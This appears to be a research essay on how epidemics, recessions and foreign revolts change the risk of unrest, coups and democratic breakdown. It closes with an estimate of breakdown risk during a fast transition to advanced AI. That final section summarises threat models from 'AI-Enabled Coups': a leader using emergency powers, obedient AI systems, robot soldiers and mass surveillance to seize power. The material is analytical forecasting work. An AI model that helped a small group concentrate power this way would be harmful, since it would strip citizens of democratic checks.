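Barrett and Chen used spikes in news coverage to identify 569 episodes of major unrest in 130 countries from the mid-1980s to early 2020. Countries with more epidemics, floods or earthquakes also had more unrest. Geography or weak institutions could explain these links, so Barrett and Chen also compared each country with itself from month to month.

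Major unrest began in about 1.4% of country-months. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the monthly chance of new major unrest was after an epidemic began than in months more than five years after one.

| Time since the epidemic began | Simple model | Preferred model | Model with all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same month | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 1–3 months | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
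| 4–6 months | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| 7–12 months | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 13–24 months | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| 25–60 months | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The preferred model controls for the time since the country's last unrest. The last column also controls for unrest in neighbouring countries, the severity of the epidemic and worldwide shocks, and none of its estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. Barrett and Chen think that controlling for worldwide shocks also removes useful information, because epidemics often strike many countries at once.

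The size of the fall is hard to believe, because the epidemics in these data killed only 163 people on average, which would hardly keep a whole country off the streets. Covid-19, which was not in the data, is more convincing evidence that epidemics reduce unrest. In March 2020 major unrest fell to its lowest level in almost five years, while phone records showed people staying away from shops and stations. The United States and Lebanon had large protests anyway, mostly over older grievances. Floods had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that the risk of infection matters more than disruption to transport.

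*A Vicious Cycle* (Saadi Sedik and Xu, 2020) examined unrest in 133 countries from 2001 to 2018 in relation to SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika. It measured unrest with a civil disorder score from 0 to 4 from a country-risk guide. Disorder was significantly higher from about 14 months after a pandemic reached a country, and the effect peaked at about 24 months. Five years later the score was still 0.1 points higher.

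A second model let growth, inequality and disorder affect one another over time. It implies the following loop:

1. A pandemic lowers output by 4.6% in the first year and by about 10% after five years.
2. It also raises inequality by 0.3 points on the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 100.
3. Lower growth and greater inequality lead to more disorder.
4. Disorder lowers output and raises inequality further.

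With this loop, the disorder score is 0.5 points higher after five years. Saadi Sedik and Xu describe the two increases as 7% and 18% of the average score, but the smaller one, 0.1 points, is only about 4% of the 2.71 average they report. The figures in points are therefore safer to use.

Their results may partly reflect the global financial crisis. Of the 220 cases in which a pandemic reached a country, 148 were H1N1 in 2009. H1N1 caused about 19,000 confirmed deaths worldwide, too few to explain a 4.6% fall in output. The financial crisis could easily have caused a fall of that size. The Arab uprisings of 2011 also came two years after H1N1, when the effect on disorder should have peaked.

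Saadi Sedik and Xu report similar results when they leave out H1N1, and similar but less precise ones when they allow for worldwide differences between years. But the 72 cases that remain without H1N1 are also a poor test. Their list of countries affected by Ebola omits Guinea and Sierra Leone but includes Liberia, Spain, Britain, Italy and the United States, all of which except Liberia had only a handful of Ebola cases.

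Both studies find no increase in unrest in the first year. They differ most clearly in the second year, when Barrett and Chen's estimates are all negative. This may be because Barrett and Chen count major unrest after mostly small epidemics, while Saadi Sedik and Xu use a rating of disorder after diseases that caused worldwide alarm.

Severe epidemics may be different. Saadi Sedik and Xu cite research by Nan Li and Mattia Coppo, who found more riots and anti-government demonstrations in the medium term after epidemics with unusually high death rates. The IMF's *COVID’s Long Shadow* (2021) also reports a higher risk of a major government crisis, typically within two years. This is the closest link between epidemics and coups, because Gassebner and colleagues found that government crises were the most reliable predictor of coups.

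### Ebola and distrust of the state

*Epidemics and Conflict* (Gonzalez-Torres and Esposito, 2020) used detailed local data on the Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2013. According to Saadi Sedik and Xu, it found that Ebola raised civil violence by more than 40% a year later, and that the effect lasted for several years after the outbreak ended.

Gonzalez-Torres and Esposito attribute the violence to low trust in the state. An epidemic requires a fast public response, sometimes including force, which weak states struggle to provide. They also found that different kinds of containment had opposite effects depending on how much people already trusted the authorities. In August 2014, soldiers in Liberia fired on people protesting the quarantine of a poor district of the capital. The next month, villagers in Womey, Guinea, killed eight members of a team that had come to teach them about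 Ebola.

The violence did not bring down the governments. The presidents of Liberia and Sierra Leone finished their terms and handed over power in 2018. Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, won re-election in 2015 and was overthrown in a coup only in 2021, after he changed the constitution and took a third term. A 40% rise in local violence therefore does not show that the risk to a president also rises by 40%.

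### Influenza and the German vote

Researchers disagree about whether the influenza pandemic of 1918 helped the Nazis. *Pandemics Change Cities* (Blickle 2020) found that German cities in regions with more influenza deaths gave a larger share of their votes to extremist parties in 1932 and 1933. These cities also spent less per head, especially on services for the young. But the link with voting remained when Blickle controlled for spending, so lower spending probably does not explain all of it.

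The flu's political effect is hard to isolate, mainly because it struck Germany in the last months of the First World War. A region with many flu deaths in 1918 may also have lost more soldiers, or been poorer and hungrier, and any of these could have affected its later politics. Blickle controlled for population changes caused by the war, but he had mortality figures for only 25 regions.

*The Political Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Weimar Germany* (Bauernschuster, Blum and colleagues, 2024) found a shift to the left instead. It covered 362 constituencies and 14 elections from 1893 to 1933, and its estimates of influenza mortality accounted for military deaths. Left-wing parties' vote share was 2.1 percentage points higher in a constituency at the 75th percentile of mortality than in one at the 25th (an earlier draft estimated 1.6). The votes came mostly from the right, and extremist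 parties did not gain.

Their evidence is stronger than Blickle's. Constituencies with high and low mortality had similar political trends before 1918 and diverged at the first election after the epidemic, in January 1919. In city data, deaths from respiratory disease predicted the shift, but deaths from other causes, including military deaths, did not. Bauernschuster and colleagues think the flu made voters care more about public health, which helped the Social Democrats because they were already heavily involved in local health insurance.

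A shift towards moderate parties could still damage democracy indirectly. Bauernschuster and colleagues cite research finding that influenza deaths in Italy increased the Socialist vote, and that fear of socialism then contributed to the rise of Fascism. Over centuries, an epidemic may strengthen democracy. *Pandemics and Political Development* finds that the parts of Germany hit hardest by the Black Death in the fourteenth century gave the Nazis a smaller share of the vote in 1930 and July 1932.

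### Covid-19 and democratic standards

In *Pandemic backsliding*, Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) recorded how 144 governments broke democratic standards in their response to Covid-19 between March and December 2020. They counted measures that were clearly disproportionate, unnecessary or discriminatory. Lockdowns and postponed elections were not violations in themselves, because international law allows governments to limit some rights in an emergency.

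| Violation | Countries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on the media | 90 | Belarus detained a journalist over an article questioning official Covid-19 statistics |
| Emergency measures with no end date | 51 | Mexico and Russia |
| Official disinformation | 39 | Tanzania's president, John Magufuli, denied the problem |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 | Zambia suspended its parliament indefinitely for part of 2020 |
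| Discrimination | 24 | Sri Lanka cremated Muslims who died of Covid-19, against their religion |
| Breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend | 11 | The Philippines confined people in dog cages |
| Widespread abuse by enforcers | 6 | Kenyan police killed at least 21 people while enforcing curfews |

Only 14 countries had no violations. Autocracies committed more violations than democracies, but many democracies committed some too. The figure for the media overstates the effect of the pandemic, because the coders could not always separate new restrictions from existing ones. Edgell and colleagues found no link between the overall severity of violations and reported deaths from Covid-19. This weakens the claim that the violations saved lives, although governments that control the press can hide deaths.

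Many of the violations ended. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2020, they declined in 55 countries, rose in 14 and stayed the same in 66. In December, 43 countries still had emergency measures without a time limit. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, 83 countries had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier. Courts and parliaments in many democracies forced governments to weaken or withdraw measures. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) found in *Pandemic Backsliding* that violations stayed high in the Middle East, North Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

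Most elections also went ahead. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 and held about twice as many on schedule. Every democracy that postponed an election in the first eight months of 2020 agreed a new date when it did so, but Ethiopia, which was not a democracy, did not. The leaders of its Tigray region then held their own election, which the federal government rejected, and civil war began in November 2020. The two sides were already in a power struggle, so the postponement was at most one of several causes.

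The pandemic seems to have done the most lasting damage to democracy where governments were already weakening it. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a research review, cites studies that found the pandemic accelerated the growth of executive power in El Salvador, Georgia, Hungary, India and Indonesia, and others that found no such effect in the Czech Republic or Slovakia. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that formally suspending some treaty obligations helped to limit abuses in countries where democracy was stable, but did not always do so where it was already eroding.

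Later figures do not show whether Covid-19 caused a lasting decline in democracy. V-Dem's percentages imply a net loss of about two democracies from 2016 to 2020 and about six from 2020 to 2025. The faster loss is consistent with a delayed effect, but V-Dem's uncertainty about how to classify borderline countries is larger than the difference between the two periods. Almost every country also had Covid-19 at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

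### Did the pandemic cause the coups of 2020–23?

Soldiers seized power nine times between August 2020 and August 2023, twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso and once each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon and Myanmar. Most of these coups had obvious political causes. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger were fighting insurgencies, and the coups in Gabon and Myanmar followed disputed elections.

The location of the coups also does not fit a strong effect of the disease. Eight of the nine were in Africa, which reported far fewer Covid-19 deaths per head than Latin America, where there was no successful coup. African countries undoubtedly failed to count many deaths, but if the pandemic had raised coup risk generally, more regions should have had coups. One coup may also have encouraged the next.

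*COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* concludes that the largest democratic declines of 2021, in Afghanistan, Myanmar and Tunisia, had nothing to do with Covid-19. This is too strong for Tunisia, where President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021, when hospitals were overwhelmed and protesters were angry about the government's handling of the epidemic and the economy. The crisis probably made his move more popular, though his conflict with parliament was older.

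The recession could have contributed to the African coups. Growth in Africa was roughly five percentage points lower in 2020 than in 2019. By Gassebner and colleagues' estimate, a drop of that size adds about 0.9 percentage points to a country's yearly coup risk, or half an extra attempt across 54 countries. Kim's estimate of about 7 points would add nearly four attempts. Chin counts 17 attempts in Africa from 2020 to 2025, so even the higher estimate would leave most of them unexplained.

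### What multiplier the record supports

The evidence suggests that major unrest is less likely than usual during an epidemic. Barrett and Chen's estimates for the fourth to sixth months imply a monthly risk of 0.2% to 0.8%, or 0.1 to 0.6 times the average of 1.4%. The risk could plausibly rise above average after a severe epidemic, but the two IMF studies' estimates differ too much to give a multiplier.

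The best starting assumption is that an epidemic does not itself change the risk of coups, irregular removals or democratic breakdown. If it also causes a deep recession, the forecaster should adjust the risk for the recession. On Burke's estimate, a five-point fall in growth multiplies the risk of irregular removal by about 1.7. The result from Gassebner and colleagues implies a multiplier of about 1.2 for coup attempts. A yearly risk of 1% would then rise in the following year to about 1.7% for irregular removal, or 1.2% for coup attempts.

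Emergency declarations matter for a different outcome, democratic decline. The 1.75 multiplier for emergencies does not automatically apply, because many governments declared emergencies in 2020 for reasons unrelated to political ambition. As with other emergencies, the risk depends mainly on whether the government was already weakening the courts or the press. The strongest warning sign is an emergency that continues after the disease has receded.

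## How regime change spreads across borders

Revolutions, transitions to democracy and coups often come in clusters, but the evidence only partly supports raising a country's estimated risk after a revolt abroad. Protests seem to spread between countries, and an autocracy that falls is more likely to become a democracy if its neighbours have just done so. But a neighbour's move to democracy does not clearly make an autocracy more likely to fall. Coups do not seem to set off other coups, although Africa since 2020 may be an exception.

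### Two explanations for a wave

Regime change can spread by diffusion, when a revolt in one country teaches or inspires people in another. Unrest can also appear in many countries because of a common shock, such as a war, a price rise or the loss of a shared foreign patron. In that case, each country would have faced unrest even if its people had heard nothing about the others. The best-known waves of regime change involved both diffusion and a common shock.

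| Wave | Example to copy | Shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1848 | The fall of the French king in February | Failed harvests and a slump in the years before |
| 1917–20 | The Bolshevik seizure of power in Russia | The First World War and the defeat of several empires |
| 1989 | Poland's partly free election | The end of Soviet military protection for communist governments |
| 2011 | The fall of the Tunisian and Egyptian presidents | Rising food prices |

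If revolts spread by diffusion, a forecaster should raise the estimated risk for countries that resemble or border the first one to revolt. A common shock instead raises the risk everywhere it hits, and the first revolt then adds little information beyond showing that the danger was real.

### How a small example can start a large revolt

Timur Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the revolutions of 1989, explains how a minor event can have a huge effect. People who dislike a government often hide it. Each has a threshold, the number of other people who would have to be protesting before that person joined in. The table shows five people's thresholds.

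| | A | B | C | D | E | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revolt abroad | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A revolt abroad encourages B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The police also frighten A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In a group of five potential protesters, A to E, A is willing to protest alone, but B and C will each join only once two others are protesting. At first, A therefore protests alone. If events abroad make B willing to join just one other person, B joins A, which brings in C, then D, then E. But if the police have also followed events abroad and deter A, nobody protests.

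The same encouragement might do nothing in a country with thresholds of 0, 3, 3, 4 and 4. That country also has one protester at first, and if any one threshold falls by one, A still protests alone. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, which is how Kuran explains why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. The model doesn't settle the argument about waves, since a bread shortage could lower B's threshold just as a foreign revolt could.

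### Telling diffusion from a shared shock

A simple comparison of coup rates can suggest contagion where there is none. Suppose each of ten countries in one region has a 10% yearly coup risk, each of ten countries in another has a 1% risk, and no coup affects any other. Coups will happen in 8.9% of the country-years that follow a coup elsewhere in the same region, and in 3.7% of the others. The first rate is 2.4 times the second because countries in the dangerous region are much more often near a recent coup.

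Giving each region its own baseline removes this error, and giving each year its own baseline removes the effect of shocks that hit the whole world. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, tested whether eight kinds of political event spread. For strikes within regions, the half of their models that ignored worldwide shocks suggested that strikes spread, and the half that allowed for these shocks suggested the opposite.

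In *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016), Houle, Kayser and Xiang identified another weakness in earlier studies. Most had tested whether autocracies with democratic neighbours were more likely to become democratic, regardless of when those neighbours had become democracies. By that test, Mexico's transition in 2000 is evidence of diffusion from the United States, which had been a democracy for about two centuries. The influence of such long-established democracies cannot explain why transitions cluster in time.

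*A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* (2014), a working paper by Houle and colleagues, examined how neighbours' recent transitions to democracy affect autocracies. It covered 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004 and separated the breakdown of an autocracy from what replaced it. About 7.8% broke down each year, and nearly a quarter of those became democracies. Neighbours' transitions had no detectable effect on whether an autocracy broke down. But when half of a country's neighbours had become democracies in the previous year, the chance that a fallen autocracy would become one too was about 50%. This effect disappeared when Houle and colleagues counted neighbours' transitions over two or three years.

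Economic slumps, by contrast, made breakdown more likely but had no clear effect on what followed. The table combines the paper's rounded estimates and assumes that the two effects are independent, which fits the paper's finding that neither changed the other.

| Circumstances | Yearly risk of breakdown | Chance that democracy follows | Yearly chance of becoming a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 7.8% | 25% | 2.0% |
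| Severe slump | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Half of neighbours newly democratic | 7.8% | 50% | 3.9% |
| Both | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |

Economic slumps can produce waves of regime change because neighbouring countries tend to have them at the same time. When none of their neighbours were in a growth crisis, 8% of autocracies were in one, compared with 68% when all of their neighbours were. In Latin America, for example, governments that had borrowed heavily could not refinance their debts after American interest rates began rising sharply in 1979, and the region had 12 transitions to democracy between 1979 and 1986.

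The size of the economic effect is uncertain. In the main model, three years of growth averaging five percentage points lower raises the yearly risk of breakdown from 7.8% to about 9.4%, a multiplier of 1.2. When Houle and colleagues used rainfall as an instrument for growth, they estimated an effect about 15 times larger, which would push the risk above 50% in the same slump. This estimate, like Kim's weather estimate for coups, is too large to believe.

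The paper detects no effect on breakdown, but a modest one is still possible. When half of a country's neighbours are newly democratic, the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from about 0.5 to 1.4. The paper also counts a coup that replaces one general with another as a breakdown, so revolutions could spread without changing its average much.

Regime similarity may also matter more than proximity. Goldring and Greitens (2019), in *The importance of regime similarity to explain democratic diffusion*, argue that dictatorships often break down along networks of similar regimes. Mongolia, which left communism in 1990, is thousands of miles from Poland but had the same kind of government. However, similar regimes often depend on the same patron, so a shared shock could explain this pattern too.

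### When a great power rises or collapses

In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), Seva Gunitsky argues that abrupt shifts of power among leading states drove the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. A rising power can impose its system by force, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe after 1945. It can also reward governments that adopt its system with trade and patronage, and the rising power's success makes the system look worth copying. Gunitsky found that these shifts had an effect independent of domestic conditions and of diffusion between countries.

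The collapse of a great power leaves its client regimes vulnerable. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev abandoned the Brezhnev doctrine, under which Moscow used force to keep communist allies in power. Houle and colleagues cite Jay Ulfelder's study of 43 episodes of liberalisation in dictatorships, in which diffusion played a key role in only seven. Six of them were in eastern Europe or Mongolia, where rulers had just lost the protection that the threat of Soviet intervention gave them, so even these six are weak evidence of diffusion.

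Houle and colleagues repeated their tests with a control for the periods that Gunitsky identifies as favourable to democracy (1917–22, 1939–47 and 1989–95), and their conclusions did not change. But almost all the information about great-power shocks in the thousands of country-years of data comes from a handful of events, which are too few to derive a reliable multiplier for the next shock.

### Why fast waves often fail

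Kurt Weyland's *Making Waves* (2014) argues that the faster a wave of revolt has spread, the less it has usually achieved. The revolts of 1848 crossed much of Europe within weeks, but France is the only country that Houle and colleagues list as becoming a democracy that year. Pushes for democracy spread more slowly through Latin America in the 1970s and 1980s and succeeded more often.

Weyland attributes the difference to who decided when to act. In 1848, people without strong organisations saw a king fall in Paris and concluded too quickly that their own would fall as easily. By the late twentieth century, leaders of parties and unions could better judge their chances and wait for a good moment.

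The success rate of attempts at regime change can also fall within a wave. Mark Beissinger's *Structure and Example in Modular Political Phenomena* (2007) studies how opposition movements copied the 2000 overthrow of Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Movements in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan brought down their rulers between 2003 and 2005, while attempts in Azerbaijan and Belarus failed. Beissinger argues that a foreign example can partly make up for poor conditions at home, so each success encourages attempts in less promising places, while rulers learn how to stop them. Houle and colleagues describe rulers learning in the same way in 2011, when the governments of Libya and Syria saw what had happened in Tunisia and Egypt and turned to harsher repression.

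A forecaster who judges later revolts in a wave by the success rate of the first few will therefore overestimate their chances. It is also unclear how reliably protest spreads. Miller and colleagues found strong evidence that it does, but *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization* reports that Brancati and Lucardi found no such evidence for pro-democracy protests. Miller and colleagues counted protests over any issue, which may explain part of the disagreement.

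### Do coups spread?

Miller and colleagues expected coups to spread less than protests. Officers planning a coup are few enough to talk directly, so they do not need a foreign event as a cue for when to act. They already know how to use force, and their success depends mostly on the loyalty of their own army.

Miller and colleagues tested whether successful coups elsewhere in the previous one, two, five or ten years made an attempt more likely, using data from 1950 to 2010. They tried seven ways of deciding which countries might influence one another, including region, shared borders, alliances, trade and language. Only 2.1% of nearly 1.2 million models showed a significant positive effect, about what chance would produce. Most estimates were slightly negative. Rulers reacted to coups in their region by dividing their ground forces among more organisations, but this did not explain the lack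 of contagion.

The data end ten years before Africa's recent wave of coups, some of which came so close together that they look like contagion. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023) points out, Niger's 2023 coup came ten months after one in Burkina Faso. Gabon's came five weeks after Niger's.

Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell argue in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* that coups are contagious because plotters watch what happens to soldiers who seize power elsewhere and act when the rewards look worth the risk. Recent coup leaders have faced weak punishment and drawn cheering crowds. In Benin, support for army rule rose from under 11% in a survey round that ended in 2013 to about a third in the latest round. But most Africans still oppose army rule, and Yekple and Mitkov (2026) suggest in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* that they want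 soldiers to remove bad leaders and then return to barracks.

Ben Hammou and Powell also think that most statistical tests allow too little time for imitation. Egypt's Free Officers overthrew their king in 1952, but similar coups did not succeed until 1958 in Iraq, 1962 in Yemen and 1969 in Libya. This criticism applies less to Miller and colleagues, whose longest window would include the coups in Iraq and Yemen. A theory that allows a gap of 17 years is also very hard to disprove, because almost any coup will follow an earlier one that its plotters could have imitated.

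In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Naunihal Singh argues that the recent wave of coups is a coincidence among countries already prone to them, not contagion, though he agrees that norms against coups have weakened. In *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023), Chin and Kirkpatrick examined all 11 African coup attempts from August 2020 to November 2022 and found little evidence that coups spread directly from one country to another. The countries affected were disproportionately poor and had recent histories of coups.

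Chin's counts suggest that the success rate of coups in Africa rose more than the number of attempts. There were 44 attempts from 2000 to 2019, a rate that would have produced about 13 from 2020 to 2025. The actual number was 17, and chance alone would produce at least that many 18% of the time. Eleven of those coups succeeded, compared with an expected 5.4, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 2% of the time. This pattern fits a shared change in conditions, such as weaker resistance from the public and foreign governments, better than a rush of imitators.

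The safest starting multiplier for a coup in a neighboring country is therefore one, which leaves the forecast unchanged. Africa's recent rate of about 5% a year already includes any contagion, so a higher multiplier would count much of it twice.

### Benin and Madagascar in 2025

Before the coup attempt of 7 December 2025, Benin had gone almost 51 years without one. Its economy was growing by 7.5%, so a recession cannot explain the attempt. Soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri seized the national television station and took the army's two most senior officers hostage. Chin writes in Modern Ghana that Tigri's speech reportedly ended with a phrase echoing the new motto of Burkina Faso's junta, which suggests some imitation.

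But Benin borders both Burkina Faso and Niger, and the jihadist war had spread from those countries into northern Benin. The plotters complained about deteriorating security and the neglect of soldiers killed at the front, much as discontented soldiers in Niger did before the failed coup of August 2026. Since both the example of coups and the war came from the same neighbours, it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

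Foreign governments helped defeat the coup attempt in Benin. Nigeria sent fighter jets and the West African bloc Ecowas sent troops, which probably persuaded undecided soldiers that the government would win. Ecowas had threatened to intervene in Niger in 2023 but did not. If plotters learn from abroad, the failed coup in Benin should discourage them.

Madagascar's coup of October 2025 followed mass protests by young people. The protests began over water and power cuts, weeks after Nepal's government fell, and some protesters carried the same cartoon pirate flag that young Nepalis and Indonesians had used. An elite army unit called CAPSAT sided with the protesters, ousted President Andry Rajoelina and installed Colonel Michael Randrianirina.

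Foreign protests could have contributed to the coup in Madagascar even if foreign coups did not. Tests of coup contagion would miss this effect because they only check whether coups lead to other coups. Protests inspired by those abroad need not end in military rule, however. Nepal's army had let a civilian take over, whereas CAPSAT had a history of intervening in politics and had helped bring Rajoelina himself to power in 2009.

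## Estimating the risk during a fast transition to advanced AI

No country has completed a fast transition to advanced AI, so we have to estimate its effect on the risk of democratic breakdown from how much earlier shocks multiplied that risk. On that basis, the risk over three years would be about 0.3% to 1.5% in a very stable democracy and 3% to 14% in one at average risk. The true risk could be well above both ranges if AI lets a small group seize power without the soldiers and officials that every earlier coup needed.

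The outcome to estimate is the end of a democracy rather than the fall of its leader. A president with an army of obedient machines would face less risk of a coup by his officers but would be a greater threat to democracy himself.

### What a fast transition would look like

Transformative AI would change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and in a fast transition it would do so in years instead of generations. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the number of AI systems that developers could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year when they wrote. Each year, the computing power needed to run each system fell about tenfold and the available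 hardware grew about 2.5-fold.

Suppose AI's contribution to research keeps growing 25-fold a year until it equals people's, which grows 4% a year. One year later, the total would be 13 times as large. The argument depends on the trend lasting and on developers not agreeing to slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields relying on physical experiments would lag, but they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

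If the past century's events had happened ten times faster, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. Courts, parliaments and elections would not have sped up, so a president's four-year term would have contained 40 years' worth of new technology.

Unlike a recession, the transition would raise output. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could double every few years, or even every few months, once robots could build factories and more robots. Workers would receive a smaller share of income, and most of the gains would go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistributed them. Power could also shift between countries, perhaps towards autocracies that save and invest more of what they produce.

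In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect the transition to advanced AI to bring job losses, sharper rivalry between states and new disputes that divide voters, such as whether AI systems should have rights. They also expect new means of coercion and persuasion, including robots that replace soldiers, cheap mass surveillance and targeted influence campaigns.

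Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could also change where governments get their revenue. Most governments fund themselves by taxing workers and the firms that employ them, so they gain by educating people and keeping them productive. If AI does most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies and would lose that reason to look after its citizens.

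### Which earlier shocks are most alike

The table shows whether earlier shocks had each of these features. The last column adds up one point for each "yes" and half a point for each "partly". The entries and the ranking that follows are judgements.

| Shock | Unfolds within years | Output rises | Gains go to a few | Many lose jobs | State needs taxpayers less | Great-power rivalry | Emergency rule | New coercion or persuasion | Points |
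|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI transition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Oil or mineral windfall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | 4.5 |
| War between states | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4 |
| Emergency powers | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | 3 |
| Labour-saving machines | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | 3 |
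| Default, currency or banking crisis | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | 2.5 |
| Epidemic | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| Recession | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | 2 |
| New communication technology | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Revolution or great-power collapse abroad | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Drought or price shock | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | 1.5 |

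Windfalls score highest, but the count weights every feature equally. Over three years, the most important feature is whether a shock gives the people in power an occasion and the means to act quickly. Emergency powers are therefore the best guide to the early years of an AI transition, followed by war and rivalry, then windfalls, then labour displacement. In a 30-year forecast, windfalls would rank first, because the effects of oil on democracy build up over decades.

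Elected leaders have ended democracies at least as often as coups have, and they can do the most with the least scrutiny during an emergency. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought worry that a war, a pandemic or political unrest could lead a head of state to use emergency powers to install AI systems throughout the government. A ministry that has dismissed its human staff cannot easily go back, even if the decree expires. Rapid technological change also weakens the usual checks. A 30-day limit on emergency powers gives parliament a month to judge whether they are still necessary, but if progress were ten times faster than normal, that month would bring ten months' worth of new technology.

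Past emergencies are an imperfect guide because leaders needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. The 75% increase in the risk of democratic decline probably also reflects which leaders choose to declare emergencies, whereas an AI transition would affect countries regardless of their leaders' intentions.

Rivalry between great powers could create the emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a leading power might attack before a rival overtakes it, and how a nuclear power with a working missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation. Fear of war alone could lead an army to deploy autonomous weapons before anyone had decided whose orders the weapons should follow. War also has the largest multiplier of the earlier shocks, about nine for leaders who had just lost a war.

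That figure applies to leaders after a defeat, and an arms race may never lead to one. A country that falls behind may be more like the loser of an international crisis, whose leader faced about 2.4 times the usual risk. An AI arms race would also make governments depend less on their citizens as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, whereas past wars made them depend more.

Resource windfalls, like AI, change whom a ruler has to please. The Intelligence Curse, by Drago and Laine, quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.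 Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that threat.

AI could therefore strengthen a ruler in a way that oil does not. In Caselli and Tesei's model of windfalls, a ruler spends part of his income on staying in power, and *δ* measures how well that spending works. With the same invented values as before (an income of 10 and a *δ* of 0.5), a rival's challenge has a 5% chance of success. If surveillance doubled *δ* to 1, the rival's chance would fall to 1.7%, even though the ruler would spend less (3.4 instead of 4.6).

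The money may not reach the ruler, however. Oil did little for autocrats while foreign companies kept the profits, and the income from AI also goes first to companies. If several companies compete to sell similar systems, prices will fall and customers will get much of the gain, leaving less profit to tax. Established democracies that found oil did not become less democratic, so the windfall evidence implies a multiplier of about one for them.

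The introduction of labour-saving machines is the only earlier shock in which output rose while many people lost their work. Threshing machines led to riots in English villages, and the spread of industrial robots increased votes for radical parties. AI could displace far more people at once, including office workers and officials, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. But there is little evidence that displacement by machines has ended a regime. Displacement by AI could also leave people with less power to resist a regime because, as Davidson and his co-authors point out, strikes achieve little if AI systems can do the strikers' work.

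The other shocks have less in common with AI, though recessions could matter more than their score suggests. If most people's incomes fell while national income rose, voters might react as they do in a recession. The multiplier of 2.3 for a year without growth might then be a better guide than the lower risk usual in a boom.

### The three-year risk

The number of democracies has recently fallen by about 1% a year, so 1% is a reasonable yearly baseline for a democracy at average risk. A rich, old democracy is much safer, and 0.1% a year is a cautious illustrative figure. Treisman's model estimated an even lower risk for the United States in 2016, but it also estimated a low risk for Germany in 1932, so there is some reason to doubt very small estimates.

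A multiplier of one means the transition makes no difference, as with windfalls in established democracies. A multiplier of two is close to the figures for emergencies (1.75) and falling incomes (2.3). A multiplier of five allows for the transition being as dangerous as losing a war, excluding cases where the victor may have removed the leader.

| Yearly risk without the transition | Three-year risk, multiplier of 1 | Three-year risk, multiplier of 2 | Three-year risk, multiplier of 5 |
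|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 14.3% |

The choice of baseline changes the estimate about tenfold, and the choice of multiplier only about fivefold. A forecaster who cannot choose between the multipliers can average the risks they produce. Weights of 40% on a multiplier of one, 40% on two and 20% on five give a three-year risk of 0.7% for the stable democracy and 6.4% for the average one.

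These figures assume that risk grows with calendar time. If it grew with technological change instead, three years at ten times the normal pace would carry 30 years of ordinary risk, or 3.0% and 26%. That is surely too high, because many causes of breakdown, such as elections, budgets and officers' careers, would still run at their normal speed. If only a fifth of the risk grew with technological change, the multiplier would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, which is within the range in the table.

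### Why overlapping shocks do not simply multiply

An AI transition could bring an emergency, falling wages and an international crisis at the same time. Multiplying together the factors by which each one raises the risk would probably count some of the risk twice.

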